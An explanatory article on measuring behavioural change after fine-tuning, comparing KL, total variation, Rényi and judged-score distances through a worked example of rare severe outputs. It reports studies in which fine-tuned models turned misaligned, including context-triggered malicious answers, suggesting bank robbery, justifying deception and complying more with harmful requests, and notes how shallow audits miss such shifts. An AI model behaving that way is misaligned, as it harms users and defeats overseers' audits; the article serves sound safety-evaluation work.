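# Measuring how fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour: choice of distance and rare severe outputs

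## What is being compared: a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works, on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. A hospital might want a chatbot that can handle clinical notes, or a shop might want one that answers in the shop's own tone. Few organisations can build such a model from scratch, because developing a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Adapting an existing model is far cheaper. Henderson, Qi and colleagues noted in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) that by January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers some means of fine-tuning or had announced plans to.

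A language model consists of layers of simple calculating units, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Fine-tuning resumes that adjustment with new examples. The same weights serve every subject, so a change that improves a model's clinical notes can also alter its answer to a question about cooking or its response to a request for help with a crime. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, call such unintended changes off-target drifts. To measure them, an auditor gives the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning and compares the outputs.

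The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, and the fine-tuned model is the model after it. In a before-and-after comparison, "base" means only the starting point, so the base model may well be a finished chatbot with a good deal of safety training. Elsewhere, researchers often use "base" for a model that has only been pretrained on raw text.

### A model as a distribution over responses

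A language model has no single answer to a prompt. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. For a prompt x and a response y consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole response is a product:

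p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the model will produce it in about 36% of attempts. The output distribution is the set of all possible responses to a prompt and their probabilities. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which changes the token probabilities and therefore the output distribution.

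These probabilities hold only under stated sampling settings. The temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Nucleus sampling drops the least likely tokens, so an output that depends on one of them can never appear. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) used nucleus sampling for its comparisons. An auditor who ran the base model at one temperature and the fine-tuned model at another would measure the effect of the settings along with the effect of the training. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compared the toxicity of seven variants of a Llama 3 model with the original, and one of the variants was the original with different sampling parameters.

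A model also has a separate output distribution for each prompt, so any overall figure is an average over some set of prompts, and the choice of set can decide the result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They sampled 100 answers to each of a set of innocuous questions. When the user was bored on a road trip, none of the answers was malicious or otherwise misaligned, so an auditor who asked only general questions like this one would have passed the model. But 8.7% of the answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

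### From responses to scores

Two responses can use entirely different words and mean the same thing, and people can't read ten million responses to compare their meanings. Most comparisons therefore use a judge, which is a classifier or a second language model that assigns a score or label to each response. A severity score is a number from a judge that is higher for more harmful responses. A polite answer about train times would get the lowest score, an insult a higher one, and workable instructions for poisoning someone a score near the top.

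Studies use scoring scales that differ in range and direction. Richter and colleagues use scores from 0 to 1, produced by an automatic toxicity scorer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is the worst score. A judge model receives a rubric for a single named behaviour, such as deception. The score is the average of all possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so half on 20 and half on 40 gives 30. A response counts as misaligned if its score is below 30 and a separate coherence score is above 50, which excludes gibberish. Two judge models from different families score every response.

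If we add up the probabilities of all responses that receive the same score, we get a distribution over scores, which is simpler than the original distribution over texts. The tail is the small share of outputs with the highest severity scores. The severe-output rate is the probability that a response's severity score reaches a stated threshold.

A score distribution, however, reflects only the property the judge scores. If a model starts answering every question in rhyme, severity scores will not show the change. Judges also make mistakes. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that their judges can misread intent or react to phrasing alone, and they had only one human annotator to check them against.

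### Why side effects are the worry

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. They gave each model harmful requests before and after a single pass through the data, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The fine-tuned models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more readily than other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues kept the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message, the same before and after fine-tuning. This was necessary because GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate before any fine-tuning was 5.5% with one system prompt and 1.8% with another.

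The other finding is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it after training on bad advice in other fields. One of their models, trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The safety loss that Qi and colleagues found is mainly a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is odder because it appears when the user has asked for nothing harmful, and a tester who checked only that model's car advice would miss it.

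By 2026 the effect was easy to produce and the harder problem was how to measure it. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and compared each of the 104 results with its own starting point. They tracked eight behaviours, among them deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on prompts outside the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they expressed the rise as a share of the room left for it to rise, so that a move from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. Averaged over everything, the shift ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. (The Qwen result may owe something to the model's unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method left untouched.)

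They also ran the short test used in most earlier work, which asks eight open questions and produces a single misalignment rate. That rate tracked the overall size of the shift fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a poor guide to which behaviours had shifted. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. The insecure-code dataset scored zero on the short test, averaged over the eight models, while discrimination rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Each combination had only one training run, so some individual figures might change on a repeat, but variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap found in two thirds of the pairs.

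### Three questions that one number tends to merge

People who ask how much fine-tuning changed a model usually want to know at least one of three things: whether anything changed, how much changed, and whether the model got worse where it matters.

Given enough samples, a statistical test can show whether a model's behaviour changed at all. For a regulator who has certified one particular model, any change may be reason to re-examine it. A developer who fine-tunes every week will nearly always find a change, so a yes-or-no result is of little use. Richter and colleagues therefore gave their test an adjustable tolerance. At zero, the test looks for any difference between the two score distributions. Above zero, it raises an alarm only if the difference is larger than the tolerance.

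Measuring how much a model changed requires a distance, meaning any number for how far apart two distributions are. The term is used loosely, since KL divergence, the most common choice, generally gives a different result when the two models are swapped, unlike a distance on a map. No distance shows whether the change was for better or worse, because it grows whether the model becomes crueller or kinder.

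Pope and colleagues supply a case where the sign matters, because ranking two altered models by amount of change would put the more worrying one second. In their method, one language model looks at paired responses and proposes a sentence describing how the two models that produced them differ. A second must then use that sentence to tell which model produced which responses to unseen prompts. They applied the method to a Llama model fine-tuned on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, and on one bank of prompts 108 of 135 proposed differences passed this test. Much of this large change was for the better, as the fine-tuned model rejected harm more consistently and put more weight on honesty. They also examined a model whose weights they had edited directly to insert ten factual corrections. Only about 41 of the 135 differences passed, but the edited model brought up the politics of Albania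 and the Soviet Union when asked about entertainers, and it was readier to justify harm or deception. A conventional benchmark that scores only the model's "yes" or "no" had shown almost no change.

A limit on distance can still guard against harm indirectly. Jung and colleagues choose training data under a limit on KL divergence, and they show that this limit also caps the average rise in the probability of any set of undesirable responses. This guarantee does not require a list of harms in advance. But the cap is the same for every set, whether its responses are toxic or merely long-winded, and for a very rare harm it can be far above any rate an operator would accept.

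So whether the model got worse where it matters has to be measured separately, with a judge of severity and attention to rare outputs. Methods that look at typical responses are not enough. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may miss rare failures because it evaluates typical generations.

### The worked example

Suppose a chatbot's responses to a fixed set of prompts fall into four kinds. Kind A is a plain answer. Kind B is an equally good answer in another style, such as a chattier one or one with more bullet points. Kind C is mildly rude. Kind D does severe harm, for instance by encouraging a desperate user towards suicide. Two teams fine-tune the same base model, producing model S (for "style") and model R (for "rare"). The table gives the probability of each kind and the number of severe outputs per day if the chatbot produces 10 million responses a day.

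| Kind of output | Base model | Model S | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B: answer in another style | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.289 |
| C: mildly rude | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| D: severe harm | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Severe outputs per day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

Real output distributions cover more texts than anyone could list, and an auditor has to estimate their probabilities from samples. Here the true probabilities are known, so any disagreement between two distances must come from how they are defined, not from estimation error.

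In model S, a fifth of all responses have moved from A to B. That puts two million responses a day in a different style, and regular users would notice within the hour. A severity judge gives A and B the same score, so its results would not change. In model R, one response in a thousand has moved from B to D, while plain and rude answers are as common as before. Severe outputs are now eleven times as frequent, with 10,000 more every day, but a tester who read 100 responses would still have about a nine in ten chance of seeing none.

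Fine-tuning moved two hundred times as many responses from one kind to another in S as in the other model, but it did not change the number of severe outputs S produced.

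## Choosing what to measure: tokens, texts, embeddings or judged scores

Before choosing a distance, an auditor has to decide what to record about each response. The record can be as detailed as the probability of every token or as coarse as one score from a judge. The options also require different levels of access. The owner of a closed model may let outsiders read its responses but not its token probabilities.

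| What the auditor compares | Access needed | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Both models' probabilities for the same text | Every shift in wording, even for tokens the software never drew | The effect of one changed token on the rest of the response |
| Whole texts | Samples and their probabilities, or a trained classifier | Everything in the response | Nothing, but the result is one number with no description |
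| Embeddings | Samples | Topic and broad meaning | Much of the exact wording |
| Answer clusters | Samples, preferably short | Which answer the model gave | Differences within a cluster |
| Judged scores | Samples and a judge | The property the judge scores | Everything else |

### Next-token probabilities

The most direct method is to feed the same text into both models and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token at each position. This is precise because the auditor reads the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated samples. Adding up the differences across positions is difficult because a few positions can matter far more than the rest.

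In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared models' next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In the fine-tuned models' solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the probabilities had barely changed at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under a more restrictive one. The team then had the base model write its own solutions, but used the fine-tuned model's token where the two models disagreed most. With the more restrictive recipe, replacing about 38 tokens per solution, fewer than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the fine-tuned model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the fine-tuned model's solutions undid the gain. Many of the swapped tokens would have looked interchangeable to a human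 reader. Averaged over all positions, the change in next-token probabilities would have been close to zero, even though accuracy had tripled.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers, spreads the change across more token positions than reinforcement learning does. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), the base model and the trained model ranked the same token first at 95.1% of positions after reinforcement learning and at 78.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

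Large token differences can also be trivial. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) searched for the positions where the predictions of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed most, based on the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They had each version continue from those positions 20 times. Most continuations differed only in formatting or minor wording. For example, one version opened a list of options with a heading where the other used bold type. Another of their methods used a language model to read whole responses and found broader differences, such as one version's tendency to write continuous narrative.

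### Whole texts

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the same access is enough to compare whole texts. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, used this approach to find abrupt changes in a model's behaviour. To compare two models, the method samples texts from both and computes each text's probability under each model, p and q. The ratio p / (p + q) is the chance that the first model wrote the text, if each model was equally likely to be picked to write it. The further these ratios are from one half, on average, the further apart the models are.

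Total variation is one distance that this procedure can estimate. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all outputs. In the worked example, if each kind of output counts as a single text, total variation from the base model is 0.2 for model S and 0.001 for model R. If someone sees one response that is equally likely to have come from the base model or the fine-tuned one, the best possible method of guessing which model produced it is right with probability (1 + total variation) / 2, which is 60% for S and 50.05% for R.

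Without access to probabilities, an auditor can't estimate total variation by counting how often each text appears, because long responses almost never repeat. Two samples of 100 from the same unchanged model may have no text in common, which would put the estimate at its maximum of 1. Arnold and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two models' samples apart. Its accuracy on new samples can stand in for the best guesser's, though a weak classifier will make the models look closer than they are.

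### The data-processing inequality

Embeddings, clusters and judged scores are all summaries of a text. A mathematical result called the data-processing inequality limits what any such summary can show. If the same fixed scorer f processes the outputs of two models with output distributions P and Q, then

D(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ D(P, Q)

where D can be total variation, KL divergence or Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Scoring can shrink these distances or leave them alone, but it cannot increase them.

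The reason is easiest to see for total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Any event about scores, such as "the severity score is at least 7", is also an event about texts, because it means the response is one of the texts with such a score. The largest gap over events about texts is therefore at least as large as the largest gap over events about scores. A distance shrinks when the scorer gives the same score to outputs whose probabilities moved in opposite directions, because the movements cancel.

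Suppose a severity judge gives A and B the same score, which merges them into one kind. The merged kind has a probability of 0.70 + 0.29 = 0.99 for the base model and 0.50 + 0.49 = 0.99 for model S. The other kinds are unchanged, so all three distances between these models are now exactly zero, even though the style change moved a fifth of the responses from A to B. For model R, the merged kind falls from 0.99 to 0.989 while D rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011, so total variation is still 0.001 and the judged scores retain the whole harmful change.

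A true difference in scores therefore proves at least that much difference in the texts, but a zero difference does not prove that the model is unchanged. The inequality holds even if a judge makes random mistakes, as long as they do not depend on which model wrote the response. A judge told which model wrote each response could score two identical models differently. To prevent this, Kempf and colleagues withheld the models' identities from their judge and randomly swapped the order of the two responses. The inequality applies to true distributions, so estimates from small samples can violate it by chance. It does not cover Wasserstein distance, whose size depends on the cost function.

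The scored distance can't exceed the full distance, so the ratio of scored to full lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the total change that a judged quality captures. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch proposed this kind of decomposition in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025) to find what percentage of a model's change during fine-tuning was in alignment, verbosity or other qualities that a judge can score.

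In total variation, severity captures 0% of the change in model S and 100% of the change in model R. Shares for different qualities can add up to more than 100%, because the qualities can overlap. For example, a judge that records only whether a response is of kind B also captures 100% of the change in model R, where the probability of B fell by 0.001. Its share and the share for severity add up to 200%. Qualities overlap in real models too. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on people's preferences, the fine-tuned models scored higher for sycophancy (by 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 10), relationship-seeking (0.63) and specificity (0.46). All three traits rose with the length of a response, and the fine-tuned models also wrote longer responses. A share for sycophancy would therefore include some of the change in length.

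### Embeddings and answer clusters

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings requires only samples, and it works even though long texts never repeat, because two texts can be close without being identical. The result depends on the choice of embedding model and on whether that model is given the prompt. Kempf and colleagues point out, for a related method, that "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend.

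Clustering goes further and treats sufficiently similar answers as the same answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, shows how much clustering can change a result. Jo fine-tuned a small Llama model to match the answers that 100 people gave to questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. Jo measured the distance from each model to the human answers, not from the base model to the fine-tuned one, but the measuring problem is the same.

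Jo first computed the model's probability for each exact answer on the human list. The base model gave these strings almost no probability, and its total variation distance from the human answers was close to 0.5. After fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.45. Jo then sampled 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar embeddings, matched the groups to human answers and rescaled the groups' probabilities to add up to 1. With this method, the fine-tuned model's average distance on new questions was 0.67, which was 0.07 lower than the base model's. For about 30% of the questions, none of the base model's answers matched a human one. Fine-tuning reduced this to 20% on new questions.

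The raw figures were not true total variation, because they left out all the probability the model gave to answers off the list, as Jo acknowledges. This is why clustering appears to have increased the distance, which the data-processing inequality forbids. With nearly all of its probability missing, the base model could not score much above 0.5, however bad its answers were. An extra category for "anything else" would have put its score close to 1. The inequality also assumes one fixed scorer, so an auditor comparing two models should pool their answers before forming clusters and keep the answers that match nothing.

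### Judged scores

A judged score can address what the auditor cares about, such as whether severe outputs have become more common. But a yes-or-no label doesn't show how harmful a response is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave fine-tuned models 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark whose judge marks whether a response complies. For one request, the judge marked both a Llama model and a Mistral model as complying, although the Llama response was essentially harmless and the Mistral response was highly toxic.

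The choice of benchmark and judge can reverse the conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models on five harmless datasets, then tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmark sets. They used two judges: Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe, and the SORRY-Bench judge.

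After training on school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses much less often than before on the SORRY-Bench prompts but more often on the BeaverTails-Intent prompts, with Llama Guard as the judge for both sets. A developer who used only one set would have reported that the training made the model safer or more dangerous, depending on the set.

The two judges also disagreed as Llama-3.2-1B went through more passes over its training data. Llama Guard's rate of harmful responses often fell while the SORRY-Bench judge's rate of compliance rose. Both results can be correct, because a model can comply with a bad request and still write something harmless. Before seeing the results, an auditor has to decide whether a rise in harmful responses or a rise in compliance counts as the model getting worse.

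A more troubling failure occurred after training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions answered with single letters. Some of the fine-tuned models also answered the safety prompts with single characters, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless responses unsafe. The harmfulness rate it measured for Qwen-3-4B rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in the version that did best on ARC. Another model, trained on true-or-false questions, replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled that unsafe as well.

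The outputs of these models had changed, so a difference in scores was to be expected. But the models had lost the ability to answer in sentences, and the judge's scores wrongly made them look more dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a reference model, next to any safety score. The coherence threshold that Domingues and colleagues applied serves the same purpose.

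### The choice of prompts

The overall distance between two models is a weighted average over prompts:

D = w(x₁) × d(x₁) + w(x₂) × d(x₂) + …

Here d(x) is the distance between the two models' responses to prompt x, and w(x) is the weight of that prompt, such as its share of real traffic. The overall distance between the two models depends on these weights.

Suppose that 1% of the prompts in the worked example come from desperate users, and that all severe outputs are responses to those prompts. The base model then does severe harm in 1% of its responses to desperate users, and model R in 11%. Total variation between the two models is 0.1 on desperate users' prompts, 0 on all other prompts and 0.001 on the full set. All three figures are correct, but they are hard to interpret unless the auditor states which prompts each one covers.

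The auditor should give both models the same prompts and compare their responses to each prompt before averaging. Pooling the responses first discards which prompt each one answered, so opposite changes can cancel. If fine-tuning made answers about cooking shorter and answers about law longer, the pooled lengths might look the same as before.

Ordinary prompts show what most users will encounter, but they can miss a specific change. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. These were enough to reveal harmful advice from a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, though such advice appeared in only 3.4% of the response pairs they checked. They also revealed that the average response length fell from 496 tokens to 68.

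The same prompts failed on a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Neither of the two methods Kempf and colleagues compared found the assumption, although it appeared when they asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even when each model answered each of those 57 prompts 200 times, the judge found the assumption in less than 7% of either model's responses, with no significant difference between the models. Part of the problem was that the judge treated the phrase "especially for women" as a sign of the assumption in one response and as neutral in another.

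Safety prompts target situations where harm is likely, so an auditor needs fewer samples to find it. But an operator can't estimate how many severe outputs to expect in a day of normal use from a rise on harmful requests alone. Safety prompts can also miss misbehaviour that appears only after innocent questions, like the fishing-trip answers that Dubiński and colleagues found. It makes sense to run both safety prompts and ordinary prompts and report the results separately, since an average would depend mostly on how many of each the auditor included.

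Prompt length can affect how clearly a measurement shows changes in a model. When Arnold and colleagues compared successive stages of the Pythia models' training, sudden changes showed up more clearly with very short prompts, such as "?" or "You", than with passages of web text.

### Sampling settings

Temperature should stay fixed across the models being compared, because its effect differs from model to model and no simple correction can remove a mismatch afterwards. Fraser and colleagues tested models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama models always had a higher average rate of compliance with unsafe requests at 0.7 than at 0, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models. Published safety benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, so their figures are hard to compare. The system prompt, any length limit and the use of a reasoning mode should also stay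 fixed.

The temperature at which people will use the model is a better choice for testing than zero. A temperature of zero makes results easier to repeat, but the software then always picks the most likely token, so each prompt yields a single response and the test misses nearly all of the output distribution. Model R could look identical to the base model in such a test and still produce 11,000 severe outputs a day at its normal setting.

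At that temperature, one response per prompt is weak evidence of how a model tends to answer it. Asked for an article on staying safe in Morocco, the Gemma model assumed a female reader in 30% of its responses, so a single sample would miss the behaviour 70% of the time. Repeating the whole test also matters. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same benchmark five times on the same model at a temperature of 0.7, the results varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could affect a researcher's interpretation. The results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models.

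Training also adds variation. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. An auditor approving one finished model can ignore this spread, but a claim about how a dataset affects models in general requires several training runs.

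With a fixed number of responses, an auditor must choose between using more prompts and drawing more samples per prompt. New prompts are generally more useful for estimating an average rate over all prompts, because a repeated sample adds information only about a prompt the auditor has already tried. Comparing two output distributions on a particular prompt requires repeated samples.

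## Comparing token probabilities: KL divergence and its relatives

An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can divide the fine-tuned model's probability of giving any response by the base model's. If fine-tuning raises a response's probability from 0.02 to 0.06, the ratio is 3. KL divergence and most of its relatives combine these ratios, over all possible responses, into one number. They differ in how much weight they give to a large ratio when the response is rare, which determines whether model S or model R appears to have changed more.

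In the formulas below, p is a response's probability under the fine-tuned model, q is its probability under the base model, and Σ means a sum over all possible responses.

### KL divergence in both directions

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over the responses that one of the models writes. If that model is the fine-tuned one, the formula is

KL(fine-tuned‖base) = Σ p × ln(p / q)

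Using the natural logarithm gives a result in nats. The logarithm is positive for responses that became more likely and negative for those that became less likely, but the average is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In model S, only the probabilities of plain answers (A) and answers in another style (B) changed:

0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.70) + 0.49 × ln(0.49 / 0.29) = −0.1682 + 0.2570 = 0.0888 nats

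In model R, B became slightly rarer and severe harm (D) eleven times as common:

0.289 × ln(0.289 / 0.29) + 0.0011 × ln(0.0011 / 0.0001) = −0.0010 + 0.0026 = 0.0016 nats

KL also measures how fast evidence builds up. Suppose someone reads responses that all come from either S or the base model, and starts with even odds between the two. If the responses come from S, the reader needs about 34 of them, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of S. The same comparison between R and the base model takes about 1,800 responses when they come from R.

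KL(base‖fine-tuned) swaps p and q, so it averages over the base model's responses. It is 0.0834 nats for S and 0.0008 for R. The direction matters most when one model produces something that the other never does. If a base model answered a prompt in French 5% of the time and fine-tuning removed this entirely, KL(base‖fine-tuned) would be infinite, but KL(fine-tuned‖base) could be as low as 0.05 nats. An auditor should therefore average over the fine-tuned model's responses to look for new behaviour and over the base model's to look for lost behaviour.

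A language model normally gives every token some probability, so infinite values come mostly from nucleus sampling and similar cut-offs.

### Four related distances

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each model with the average of the two, m = (p + q) / 2. Since m is at least half of p and half of q, neither p / m nor q / m can exceed 2, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. It also stays the same if the models swap places. The Qwen team's *Sparse but Critical* uses it instead of KL for these reasons, and because a few extreme values can't dominate its average.

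Total variation depends only on the differences between probabilities, not their ratios. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0011 counts as much as a rise from 0.5000 to 0.5010.

Chi-squared divergence squares each change in probability and divides the result by the base model's probability, so a change of a given size counts for more if the output was rare under the base model. In model R, the rise in D contributes 0.001² / 0.0001 = 0.01, while the equal fall in B contributes about 0.000003. Like KL, chi-squared is infinite if the fine-tuned model can produce an output that the base model can't.

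The maximum log-ratio, also called the Rényi divergence of infinite order, is the largest value of ln(p / q) for any response, without any averaging. If its value is c, fine-tuning has made no event more than eᶜ times as likely, however rare the event was. The value for R is 2.398, so no event became more than 11 times as likely. Direction matters here too. Swapping p and q gives 0.336 for S and 0.003 for R. The value for R is so small because no kind of output became much rarer.

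| Distance | Formula | Possible range | Model S | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Half the sum of absolute differences between p and q | 0 to 1 | 0.200 | 0.001 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) | 0 to 0.693 | 0.0213 | 0.0002 |
| KL(fine-tuned‖base) | Σ p ln(p / q) | 0 to infinity | 0.0888 | 0.0016 |
| KL(base‖fine-tuned) | Σ q ln(q / p) | 0 to infinity | 0.0834 | 0.0008 |
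| Chi-squared | Σ (p − q)² / q | 0 to infinity | 0.195 | 0.0100 |
| Maximum log-ratio | Largest ln(p / q) | 0 to infinity | 0.525 | 2.398 |

### Why only the maximum log-ratio ranks model R first

Model S is 200 times as far from the base model as R in total variation, 54 times as far in KL(fine-tuned‖base) and about 20 times as far in chi-squared. The gap narrows as the distance gives more weight to probability ratios, but S remains further away because all three distances also weight each output by some measure of how common it is. In KL, the logarithm of R's elevenfold rise in severe outputs is 2.4, which is multiplied by their probability after fine-tuning, 0.0011. The largest increase in S is only a factor of 1.7, but it applies to half of all responses. The maximum log-ratio ignores how common outputs are, so it ranks R as further from the base model than S.

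Rényi divergences fill the space between KL and the maximum log-ratio. The formula for order α is

D(α) = ln(Σ p^α × q^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1 and the maximum log-ratio as α goes to infinity. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + chi-squared). Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios, which can change how two models rank. At order 4, model S still has a slightly larger divergence than model R, 0.313 against 0.300. At order 5, R has the larger divergence, 0.710 against 0.355. An auditor can therefore choose an order that gives either model the larger divergence, and has to justify the choice by how much rare outputs matter.

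The maximum log-ratio is nearly impossible to estimate from samples. An auditor can compute the ratio only for sampled responses, and the largest ratio may belong to a response that neither model would write in a million attempts. The sample therefore gives only a lower bound on the maximum. Grouping responses into kinds and counting them helps only somewhat, because a rare kind may be missing from the base model's sample. A sample of 10,000 base-model responses has a 37% chance of containing no severe output, and the estimated ratio would then be infinite if the fine-tuned model produced even one.

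Even the true value would be of little use for a real model. A string of gibberish whose probability rose from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9, far above R's, although no user would see it. R comes first in the example because there are only four kinds of output and severe harm rose by the largest factor.

### From tokens to whole responses

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. KL over whole responses therefore splits into one term per position:

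KL(response) = KL(1st token) + average KL(2nd token) + average KL(3rd token) + …

Each term compares the two models' next-token probabilities after the same opening text, averaged over the openings that the fine-tuned model writes. No term can be negative, so KL grows with the length of the response. If every position adds 0.01 nats, the KL is 0.1 nats for a ten-token answer and 10 nats for a thousand-token answer.

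Whole-response KL is a sum over tokens, which makes it hard to compare across prompts or models. A model that has only learned to write longer answers will tend to have a larger KL. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, but it also dilutes a large change at a few positions. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence approach their maximum on long texts, because small differences accumulate until a reader with both sets of probabilities could nearly always tell which model wrote the text. Neither distance then distinguishes a moderate change from a drastic one.

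### Estimating KL from samples

Auditors can't sum over all possible responses, so they estimate KL by sampling. The simplest method is to draw responses from the fine-tuned model, compute ln(p / q) for each, and take the average. This estimate is correct on average but can vary a lot from sample to sample. In model S, each plain answer contributes −0.336 and each answer in the other style 0.525, so a small sample with enough plain answers gives a negative estimate, even though KL itself can't be negative.

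The same method fails more worryingly for model R. Plain and rude answers contribute nothing, an answer in the other style contributes −0.003, and a severe output contributes 2.398. A sample of 100 responses will usually contain no severe output, and the estimate is then zero or slightly negative, so R looks unchanged.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, proposed a steadier estimator. At each position of a sampled response, it computes the exact KL from the probabilities both models give to every token in the vocabulary, not only the token drawn. It then adds up these values across the response. Amini and colleagues proved that the result is correct on average, never negative, and at most as variable as the simple method's. The method adds little computing time but requires the full list of next-token probabilities.

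They tested the new method on GPT-2, a small model, by estimating the KL divergence between the original and a version fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The KL was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.16 for the simple method and 0.11 for the new one, so the new method needs roughly half as many samples for the same precision.

Amini and colleagues also tested a popular correction that adds q / p − 1 to each sample's value. This term averages zero and keeps every estimate non-negative. With the usual setting, however, the corrected estimates averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. This happened because the fine-tuned model still occasionally wrote a negative review. The base model was far more likely to write such reviews, so q / p was enormous for them. Drawing more samples raised the chance of including one.

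The steadier estimator takes account of a rare token even when the sample does not contain it, because it reads that token's probability at the point where the text could have branched. It can't measure any differences further along the branch. If fine-tuning changed only what a model writes after a rare opening, an auditor still needs samples that begin that way. (The size of the KL also indicates how many of one model's responses it would take to estimate a rare rate in the other.)

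### A few positions can carry the change

The change can be uneven within a response, which the averages don't capture. The Qwen team's swapping experiments showed this for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers and favours those that earn a reward. The team replaced a token only where the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold. Swapping a few dozen tokens per solution was enough to create or undo the gain from the more restrictive training recipe.

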